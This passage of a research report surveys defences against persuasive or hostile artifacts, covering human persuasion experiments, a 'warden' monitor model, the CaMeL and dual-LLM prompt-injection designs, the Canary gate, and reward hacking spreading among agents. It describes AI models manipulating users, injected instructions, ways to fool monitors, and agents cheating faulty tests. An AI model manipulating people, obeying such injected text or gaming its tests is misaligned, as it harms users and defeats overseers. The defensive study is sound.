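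Both designs also give up much of what people want from an advanced AI. In *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask the two kinds of Oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best ideas for the counterfactual Oracle had it predict what people would have achieved if they had done a difficult piece of work themselves. After an erasure, people would have to do the work so that the scorer could compare it with the prediction. With erasures in 1 percent of cases, a laboratory could get a hundred predicted research reports for roughly the cost of writing one. This makes the design much more useful, but it brings back long texts and the need for a scorer that can compare them.

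### Artifacts that somebody else made

An analyst can't apply a reward rule to a finished letter, a message from space or an AI system trained by a stranger, because whatever selected the content has already finished. If the letter's author claimed to be a counterfactual Oracle, the security team would have one more claim to check and couldn't confirm it from the text alone. Even a laboratory that trains its own model can rely on these incentives only to the extent that training produced the behavior it rewarded.

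But a reader who doesn't control the system's incentives can still use erasure as a test. Suppose an untrusted system offers a series of forecasts. The reader seals a random half before anyone sees them, publishes the rest and compares both halves with the outcomes. A forecaster that has settled on 10.5 for the company would be exactly right when published and wrong by 4.5 when sealed. A large gap would reveal influence that the published forecasts alone would not show. A small gap would offer limited reassurance, since a system could behave well during the test and use its influence later.

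A reader can also limit the answer without the maker's cooperation. If the artifact is a program that answers questions, such as the library in Hippke and Learned's scenario, its operators can connect it only to a display with 32 lights. They can't receive a cure for cancer this way, but they can list their own 32 candidate drugs, ask which is most promising and test it against one chosen at random. A persuasive explanation can't affect the comparison because the display can't show one.

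A letter can't answer questions, so a person or program has to turn its prose into a short answer. Software can extract simple facts, such as the letter's length or whether a digital signature is valid. Judging the argument requires a reader, who is exposed to all 3,000 bits of each page. If that reader is an AI model, its developer can restrict what it passes on, as a later section discusses.

These limits must be stricter for an artifact from an unknown source than for the Oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe. Their Oracle has an incentive to choose the best answer on the list, but an unknown system may choose the worst, so every answer must be one the reader can accept. The unknown system may also plan across many questions. Five bits a day add up to 1,825 bits in a year, more than half a page of text, and a hundred teams with their own copies could collect that much in four days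 if they pooled their answers. Operators therefore need to limit the total number of bits as well as the bits in each answer, and the total must include every copy whose answers reach the same readers.

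## Human readers: persuasion experiments and a second model that warns the user

An analyst who has to judge a ten-page letter can't reduce it to a choice among 32 answers, so her team needs to know how much such a text could change her opinion. Researchers have measured this mostly by asking people for an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, having them talk to an AI model that argues for one side, and asking again.

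### How far a text or a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People who talked to GPT-4.5 ended up about 10.5 points closer to its position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A 200-word message by the same model moved readers by about 7 points. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, an older model, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

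The letter is more like the 200-word message, because it can't answer questions, but it is many times longer. A shift of 7 points would matter mainly to an analyst who is already close to releasing the program. Suppose her team releases files that seem less than 10 percent likely to be malicious. A letter that lowers her estimate by 7 points would lead her to release the program if she started at 15 percent, but not if she started at 60 percent.

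Averages also hide large differences between people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. They sorted 84 of the conversations into two groups. Opinions shifted by an average of 4 points in one group of 44 conversations and by an average of 44 points in the other 40. People in the second group shifted early and then drifted partway back. If an analyst records her estimate after each page of a letter, the first few pages may therefore deserve the closest check.

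Models are now better at persuasion than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI models with several kinds of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and all 56 chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, while the models moved them 13.9 points more than the neutral chat.

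The study also measured behavior by having professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each ask people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence.

Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. This helps little when a team has to decide about a file on the same day. The follow-ups came after a month or more, so they don't show how much waiting overnight would help.

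### Many claims, whether or not they are true

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, instructing AI models to use facts and evidence increased their persuasive effect by 27 percent over a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to people's personal information, a common fear about AI persuasion, helped much less, adding less than half a point on average.

The same study tested a mild form of optimization by trial and selection. At each turn, a model generated at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points. It raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to about 9, similar to the effect of a much larger commercial model.

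The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that models persuade people largely by making many checkable claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited one group of models to the debaters' usual message length and writing speed, the number of claims fell to about 12 and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. The restricted models were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against the AI.

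This restriction on length and speed resembles a quarantine rule, and it reduced persuasion by roughly 30 percent without anyone having to recognize manipulation. A team could do something similar with a letter by giving the analyst a few claims at a time and letting her check them before she sees more. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

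Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. Across four experiments, they asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. Participants rated the promoting model's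 arguments as stronger and more informative. The one advantage for truth was that changes of 40 points or more were more common among people who heard the case against the theory (16 percent, compared with 7 percent).

The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories almost as effectively, raising belief by 11.9 points. In a third experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims in its case for the theories fell from 23 to 6 percent, and the increase in belief fell to 4.6 points, partly because the model sometimes abandoned the task and argued against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept about 64 percent of its earlier effect by selecting true but misleading facts.

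In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory raised belief by about 11 points. An analyst who confirms every sentence in the letter therefore also has to look outside it for facts that a fair account would have included.

A fourth experiment compared newer models. Three of them raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Training a model to respond this way protects the people who talk to it, but someone writing a hostile letter can use a different model.

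### Manipulative language is a poor guide

A filter for guilt, fear and false urgency would remove much of the danger if the most manipulative texts were also the most persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether they are in nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or health supplements, while others read cards that favored one side. Two versions of the model had the same kind of hidden goal. One was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. The other was not, and its developers told it not to deceive.

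In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, though they may not have caused it. The first version did better in some of the finance and health tests.

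The results also varied by topic and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions sometimes did worse than the cards. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures. A laboratory therefore can't measure persuasion on one topic and apply the figure to security analysts reading about software.

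### Experience and correction

People become more cautious when they catch a source being wrong. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. On each question, the persuader argued for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that the persuader's input might not be helpful.

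People working alone got 70.2 percent right. They got 82.4 percent when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1 percent when it argued for the wrong one. With paid human persuaders, the figures were 78.0 and 62.4 percent, so Claude had a larger effect in both directions.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question. The decline came almost entirely from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once participants had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude's advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. Humans who argued for a wrong answer didn't lose influence in this way.

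The quiz takers could learn this only because they knew some of the answers. An analyst questioning an untrusted AI could mix in questions she can already answer. This would expose a careless deceiver, but not one that lies only about what she can't check. A letter gives her even less to learn from, since it is usually the only one she gets from that sender.

Correction can also work well once somebody has discovered a deception. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and another AI refuted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the conversations. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew that the model had been set up to mislead people. An analyst reading the letter doesn't yet know that it was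 written to mislead her, and by the time she finds out, the program may already be running on the engineers' machines.

### People whose job was to check

In a study of 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), professionals tried to check an AI's work, whereas the participants in the earlier studies were mostly having a conversation or taking a quiz. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article by Walsh from MIT's business school, describes how the employees used GPT-4 to analyze a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's answers.

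When the consultants asked for justification or pointed out problems, GPT-4 often defended its original recommendation, in a pattern the researchers call persuasion bombing. It first added statistics and other supporting information. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, without changing its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the user.

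GPT-4 had no hidden goal in this study, so a system can put pressure on the person checking its work even if nobody designed it to. But the study is better evidence of what the model wrote than of how much it changed the consultants' decisions. A person who asks for a justification will also usually get one, whether the original answer was right or wrong. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, and neither article explains the difference.

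Questioning an artifact is a weak way to verify it, because each answer is another chance to persuade the analyst. Walsh reports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to have separate AI models criticize the output. For the security team, this means running the program or reading its code instead of replying to the letter.

Content moderators spend far longer with persuasive material than any participant in these experiments. For *The Trauma Floor* (The Verge, 2019), Casey Newton interviewed current and former moderators who had reviewed Facebook posts for a contractor in Phoenix. He reported that one person at the site went around promoting the idea that the Earth is flat. A former employee said he had begun to question aspects of the Holocaust, and another said he no longer believed that the September 11 attacks were terrorism.

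These accounts are testimony and can't show how often such changes happen. Nobody had recorded what the moderators believed before they started, and the moderators talked to one another and worked under great stress. They judged whether posts broke Facebook's rules, which doesn't require working out whether a claim is true. If repeated exposure was the cause, a team that reads hostile material every day should rotate its readers and watch for gradual changes that a test of a single letter would miss.

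### Does a warning beforehand help?

Warning people is the easiest countermeasure. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a model set up to change their minds. The notice reduced the change in their views by 48 percent. A longer version that also revealed which side the model would argue for worked no better.

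The benefit looks smaller in scale points than as a percentage. The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points in the first experiment and by just over 3 in the second. It did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

The content of a warning matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a persuasive chatbot about policies on which earlier participants had been relatively easy to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points when the label also disclosed the chatbot's aim and quoted its instructions. Participants probably learned nothing new from the plain label, because 98 to 99 percent of every group knew they had talked to an AI.

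A security team can't quote the instructions behind a letter from a stranger. But the general notice in Orchinik and Rand's experiments didn't depend on knowing such instructions, so the team could still warn the analyst that the letter may be selective and may have been written to get the file released.

In both studies, about half of the effect remained after forewarning, so forewarning alone isn't enough. BCG Henderson Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, describes an experiment on business problems in which people who used GPT-4 did 23 percent worse than people who worked without it. Even participants who had been warned that it could be wrong did not challenge its output. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two shopping experiments with 2,012 people in which an AI steered some of them toward sponsored books. Labels modeled on those of online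 shops appeared insufficient. Most participants kept their book even after learning the system's purpose, though some may have just liked it.

A warning might also make an analyst reject honest letters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants argued back more when they knew the chatbot's purpose, but arguing against a sound explanation can also lead to a wrong verdict. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning instead of more skeptical in general. The experiments used political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they couldn't test whether warned participants reached more correct conclusions.

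### The warden experiment

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a second AI model, the warden, which reads the conversation as it develops and can point to a particular sentence, unlike a warning given beforehand. After each message from the assistant, the warden either does nothing or sends the user a private note of two or three sentences with a risk rating and one suggested action. It can't block or change anything, so the user still makes the decision.

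The 120 participants each made four decisions with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant had a hidden goal in two of the decisions, chosen at random, and was honest in the other two. Half of the experimental conditions included a warden. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model given instructions but no special training, and it was weaker than the adversary, Gemini 3 Flash.

The warden reduced the adversary's success rate from 65.4 to 30.4 percent. The effect differed between the scenarios:

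| Decision | The adversary's hidden goal | Reduction in its success | Effect of the warden when the assistant was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment fund | A fund with a high broker fee | 45 points | Made some users focus more on the worst case |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the user's entire home folder | 39 points | Users often offered narrower access |
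| Choosing a plan for a board meeting | The riskier plan | 38 points | More users chose the better plan |
| Hiring one of two candidates | The weaker candidate | 19 points | Mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

The reduction in the hiring scenario was not statistically significant. Each scenario had only about 30 hostile conversations with a warden and 30 without, too few to measure the differences between scenarios precisely. The differences still make sense, because a request for an entire home folder is plainly excessive for a website project, and a user can check an investment by calculating its expected return. Hiring, however, is a matter of judgment, and an honest adviser and a dishonest one may both raise doubts about a candidate.

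The hiring scenario is also the closest to judging a letter, because the adviser manipulates largely through what they emphasize. The security team should therefore expect a warden to help less than it did on average, unless the team has facts the warden can check the letter against.

With honest assistants, the warden reduced the share of good decisions by an average of 8.6 points. Whether this cost is acceptable depends on how common hostile assistants are and how much harm they do. Let *q* be the share of assistants that are hostile, and suppose that one successful manipulation costs as much as *c* good decisions lost to false alarms. The warden is worth using if

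35.0 × c × q > 8.6 × (1 − q).

If both mistakes are equally bad, *c* is 1 and more than about 20 percent of assistants have to be hostile. If releasing a hostile program is 100 times as bad as wrongly holding a harmless one, the threshold falls to about 0.25 percent. Everyday chatbot users may therefore have little reason to want this warden, while a team that handles suspect files has a strong reason to want it.

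The warden may have worked because its presence reminded people to be careful, much as a general warning would, or because they followed its specific advice. Participants tended to trust it, rating it 3.9 out of 5 on average. The results can't be compared with those for forewarning, which other researchers tested on opinions instead of decisions.

### Simulated users and weaker wardens

To compare more designs, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the human users with language models in a benchmark called COAX-Bench. It has 14 scenarios, including one in which a sandboxed AI requests unrestricted internet access from its safety operator. They ran 16,212 conversations. In the main set of 9,408, the warden reduced the adversary's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent. It also reduced honest assistants' success rate by 14.8 percentage points, a larger drop than with human users.

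Within each family of models, the adversary was the most capable member and the simulated user the least capable. The researchers varied the strength of the warden:

| Warden | Adversary's success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Same model as the user | 13.5% |
| Medium capability | 12.8% |
| Same model as the adversary | 10.8% |

Even the weakest wardens therefore provided most of the protection. This is useful for quarantine, because a team may have to examine the output of a system more capable than any model it trusts.

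But simulated users aren't good substitutes for people. The models in COAX-Bench were harder to manipulate than the human participants and followed the warden's advice much more closely. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models fail to reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation. An AI judge rated how human the changes looked, giving real people 80 out of 100, an ordinary model playing a person 65, and a simulation that kept an explicit record of connected beliefs 81, though scores from an AI judge are limited evidence. For now, simulations are better for finding promising warden designs than for estimating how well a warden would protect a person.

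### Could the warden be persuaded too?

A warden has to read the same hostile text as the person it protects, so the text might mislead both. The simulations give some evidence against this. Even the weakest warden, which was the same model as the simulated user, reduced the adversary's success by 21 points. It should have helped much less if reading the conversation were enough to sway that model.

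The second copy, the warden, had an easier job than the simulated user because it didn't have to reply to the adversary or make the decision. Its instructions also listed signs of manipulation, such as false urgency and growing pressure after resistance, and they may account for much of the benefit. When the researchers gave the simulated user a similar list and no warden, it did almost as well, although several of the wardens still gave better results.

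However, the adversary's instructions didn't mention the warden, so the adversary had no reason to try to deceive it, whereas the maker of an optimized letter would. Suppose that 5 percent of his drafts mislead the analyst, that the warden overlooks a fifth of those, and that the drafts succeed or fail independently. Then 1 percent get past both. If he can test a hundred drafts on both readers, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This is better than the 99.4 percent without a warden, but still not safe. The team would gain more by keeping its choice of warden and instructions secret, since the maker could then test his drafts only on a substitute.

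He might not need to test them if the warden looks for the wrong things. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a model that used manipulative tactics much more often was no more persuasive in conversations about policy. So a letter that contains selected true facts and no pressure could persuade its reader and give the warden nothing to report. Costello and colleagues also suspect that AI monitors would have difficulty with misleading selections of true statements.

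A compromised warden would be worse than none, because its private notes would present the letter's argument as trusted advice. The team could prevent this by allowing the warden to send only a fixed message, such as "possible manipulation," much as a low-bandwidth Oracle can give only approved answers. But this would also remove much of the protection that a reliable warden provides. In the simulations, the adversary's success was 23 points lower with full explanations than with a bare risk notice.

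The team can avoid some of this trade-off by giving the warden information that the letter's author doesn't control. If the warden has the program's code and network log, it can report that the program runs downloads without checking their signature. The analyst can confirm this herself, so she doesn't have to trust the warden's judgment of the letter's tone.

### From paid participants to trained analysts

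Trained analysts have several advantages over the people in these experiments. The political conversations usually lasted about ten minutes, and the quiz takers were not allowed to search the web. An analyst can take a day, consult reference works and run tests. Most of the opinion experiments also concerned questions without a settled answer, or theories people were already unsure about. It is much easier to establish whether a program contacts an unknown server.

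Knowledge and experience may help, but the evidence is modest. Costello and colleagues found that more educated participants were slightly harder to persuade and that frequent users of AI were more resistant. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. None of these groups was close to immune. The digital forensic examiners described earlier were professionals, yet a brief account of the case affected how much evidence they found. Training in malware may also do little to protect an analyst when the letter's argument is about a contract or a deadline.

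Other differences make the experiments too reassuring. The researchers told participants the truth afterwards and avoided serious harm, and most of their models worked from a short set of instructions. A determined attacker could test a letter many times, choose a target and continue the correspondence for months. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, whereas an analyst at the end of a long shift may read the letter less carefully.

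A team therefore shouldn't use the exact figures to estimate how often a trained analyst would release a hostile file. The finding that models can change people's opinions is more dependable, since it held in several countries, on many topics, and with both true and false claims. The team should assume that its analysts can be persuaded too, and base the release of a file on tests whose results don't depend on the analyst's opinion.

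## AI readers: keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or install software. If an agent reads a hostile letter, the letter can affect every step it takes afterwards. Developers can prevent this by having one model read the letter and another use the tools, so that the model with the tools never sees the letter.

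### One model reads and another acts

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the basic design. Simon Willison, a programmer who had given prompt injection its name the year before, divides an assistant into three parts:

- The *privileged model* receives the user's request and can use tools, but gets no text from outside sources.
- The *quarantined model* reads outside text and has no tools. Willison assumes that it could "go rogue at any moment."
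- The *controller* is ordinary software that runs the tools and passes material between the models.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of her latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a label, such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only the label and outputs an instruction to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and signals to the privileged model that VAR2 is ready. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary without passing its text to the privileged model.

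Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to sort a text into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it to the privileged model. He still calls his solution "pretty bad," because it makes assistants harder to build and use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

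### CaMeL step by step

The design also leaves the privileged model dependent on data from the quarantined model, which a hostile file can manipulate. Suppose a manager on the security team tells the assistant to send the team's report on the suspect file to the engineer named in the letter. The privileged model plans this correctly, but only the quarantined model can look up the engineer's address. A hostile letter can make the quarantined model return an accomplice's address instead, so the report goes to the accomplice even though the assistant has taken only the steps the manager asked for.

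Debenedetti and colleagues described this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, and built a system called CaMeL to solve it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. It would handle the manager's request as follows:

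1. **Plan.** The privileged model sees only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the letter, gets the engineer's address from the quarantined model and sends the report there.
2. **Read.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It gives the letter to the quarantined model and accepts only an email address in return.
3. **Tag.** The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. The address is tagged as coming from the letter, and the report is tagged as readable only by staff.
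4. **Check.** Before each use of a tool, a rule inspects the values and their tags and either allows or denies the action. If the address is in the company directory, the report goes out. Otherwise the interpreter blocks the email or asks the manager to approve it.

The letter can still influence which address comes back, but it can't add a step to the program, and the rules limit where the report can go. But somebody has to write and maintain those rules. Willison also warns that people who constantly have to approve actions may start approving everything.

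### Results and successors

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases and 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying bills and answering messages. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no injection within their threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

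Later tests confirm CaMeL's security but find a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's rules halves the number of banking tasks it completes. The tests used different settings, but the rules probably account for much of the lost usefulness.

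Several 2026 systems try to improve on CaMeL. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) deals with agents that remember things between requests. In its example, an agent saves an invoice with a criminal's account number on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. SPA stores such results with their tags and shows later planners only a description of them. *Kairos* (2026) enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the systems it acts on. It keeps nearly all of the agent's usefulness but lets a small number of attacks succeed.

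| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rerun in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| SPA, from Girrens and Wang | 0% | 29% (53% with its flow rules off) |
| *Kairos* | 2.7% (47.0% undefended) | 85.1% (82.7% undefended) |

On a harder benchmark with open-ended tasks, attacks on Kairos succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, but it completed only 37.1 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5 percent for the undefended agent.

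Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before anything runs. CaMeL's rules apply to one action at a time, so they can't easily express requirements about order. With this check, the security team could require an independent test before any plan releases a program from quarantine. If a plan released a program without that test, software would reject it before any model had read the letter.

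Garby and colleagues found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. For example, its interpreter runs inside a loop that retries after a failure, and nothing tracks the information that passes through that loop. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can cause many attempts can collect the whole secret. To fix such leaks, the researchers designed a programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound. An agent written in this language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks and was about as useful as CaMeL with its rules switched off.

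These systems have most trouble with tasks in which outside text is supposed to determine the action. SPA's usefulness fell mainly because its rules rejected plans that used outside data in sensitive steps, which many legitimate tasks require. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeed most often when the user names no action and lets the content determine it. Examining a suspect artifact is hard for the same reason, because the verdict must depend on the artifact's content.

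### The letter in a two-model system

Suppose the manager wants the case file to record whether the ten-page letter asks the team for anything. Under the plan, the quarantined model answers one question, whether the letter contains a request, and the interpreter accepts only "yes" or "no." The letter then adds one bit to the case file. It might cause a wrong answer, but the famous name, the deadline and the explanation on page four don't enter the file.

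Even a one-bit answer is too much if the plan relies on the wrong question. If the plan releases the file after a "yes" to whether the program is safe, the letter only has to change that answer to get the file released. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack branch steering. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner writes a program with about 40 branches before it has seen anything, and yes/no checks of the screen select among them. The system keeps up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

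No text on the screen can add a step to that program. But the plan already included clicking on cookie notices, so when the researchers put a fake one inside an advertisement, the model that looked for cookie notices found it, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The security team can reduce this risk by asking the quarantined model only about the letter and answering questions about the program by testing it.

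Suppose the manager asks for a summary instead. The privileged model still never sees the letter, and the rules allow the interpreter to show the summary to the manager. She reads that the program tried to connect because it checks for updates when it starts. The summary accurately reflects the letter, but it also gives the letter's main argument to the person who decides. It may persuade her more easily than the letter would, because it is shorter and comes from the team's own software.

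An accurate summary of a misleading letter isn't a successful attack by the usual definition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an injection as successful when a model obeys an instruction in outside text, causing the agent to take an unplanned action or the plan to use a corrupted value. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded misleading summaries from their goals, and that the danger grows as people act on more text written by agents.

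Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the missing protection a name, judgment integrity, and a definition. Let *q* be the user's question, *d* the material the model has to read, and *J* its decision. An attacker adds some content *δ* that doesn't change the correct answer, such as praise from famous people. The decision should then stay the same:

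J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where ⊕ means that the attacker has inserted *δ* into *d*. They credit CaMeL with full protection of actions and data flows but none of judgment.

A model that met this condition would ignore the famous name and the deadline in the letter. It might still accept the claim about updates, because that claim is relevant to whether the program is safe, so someone still has to check it against the code.

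If people need more than one bit, the quarantined model can fill in a form. It could choose the type of request from a list, copy out any dates, and list each factual claim without the argument around it. Any free-text field can still carry persuasion. CaMeL's tags let the interface show beside each claim that it comes only from the letter, so the manager doesn't mistake it for her own team's finding.

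### Canary: narrow verdicts and votes

*Canary* describes a gate that GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, tested in June 2026. The gate classifies untrusted material before a more capable agent reads it. A written policy defines what counts as harmful, and three inexpensive models without tools each read the material and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless." The gate opens if at least two answer "harmless." Otherwise it stays closed, including when missing or malformed answers leave no majority.

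A missing verdict therefore never counts as a pass. If text makes Canary's models refuse, report a fault or write something other than a verdict, as some malware tries to do, it can delay the analysis but can't produce a pass.

The policy determines what the models look for. GitHub Next gives the example of a software update that adds an installation script and a note telling automated reviewers to call the update safe and not to mention the script. Models applying a policy on prompt injection would catch the note, and models applying a policy on malicious software would catch the script despite the note.

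GitHub Next tested the gate on 400 software updates and 190 conversations, half of them harmful. It made the harmless conversations by removing the injected text from the harmful ones, so a model couldn't tell the two kinds apart by topic.

| Models | Harmful inputs missed, of 295 | Harmless inputs blocked, of 295 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini | 4 | 0 |
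| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini | 4 | 3 |

The three cheaper models almost matched the expensive one, for less than half the price under GitHub's billing rules at the time.

An attacker who could test text against the gate would probably succeed more often than the fixed examples in this benchmark. Ma and colleagues let an attacking model revise its text, telling it only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard, a filter trained to recognize injections, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o mini, but the revised attacks succeeded 28 percent of the time. Some defenses that restrict an agent's actions held up much better.

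The ten-page letter might also pass the gate even if the gate works as intended. The letter is polite, addresses human readers and gives no orders to a machine, so a policy on prompt injection could reasonably classify it as harmless. The more capable agent would then read all ten pages. In this system, "harmless" means only that the analysis may continue, so a team shouldn't treat the label as evidence that the letter is true.

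### Copies of one model are not independent readers

Voting helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses 5 percent of hostile letters, and a letter gets through if at least two of them miss it. If the misses are independent, the chance is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 percent.

If the three readers are copies of one model and always miss the same letters, the chance is still 5 percent, so the two extra add nothing.

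Copies of the same model make errors that are only partly independent. A model chooses its words partly at random, so two copies can give different verdicts on the same letter, and voting reduces the errors this randomness causes. Voting can't correct a weakness in what the model learned, because every copy has the same one. An optimized letter exploits such weaknesses, so one that misleads a single copy will probably mislead the others.

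Using models from different companies should help, and GitHub Next concluded from its tests that this diversity matters. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may still share some weaknesses. GitHub Next's list of future work includes tracking failures that several model families share. A team can also give its readers different evidence, such as by showing one model only the letter and another only the program's code.

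Readers can also lose their independence by seeing one another's conclusions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

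When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record contained only honest work. Nobody had argued for cheating, and each agent that cheated wrote its own code.

Even a plain statement of fact had a large effect. When agents working alone were told that the system marks code as accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. By comparison, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated when they weren't told this.

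A cheat can still influence other agents after a reviewer rejects it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The security team could face a similar problem if it marks the letter as hostile but leaves it in a case log that other agents read. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record stops the cheating from spreading.

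When an honest agent warned the team in chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record hadn't labeled the cheat, but 82 percent cheated if the record had already marked it as accepted. A team should therefore share doubts about a file before anyone records a verdict.

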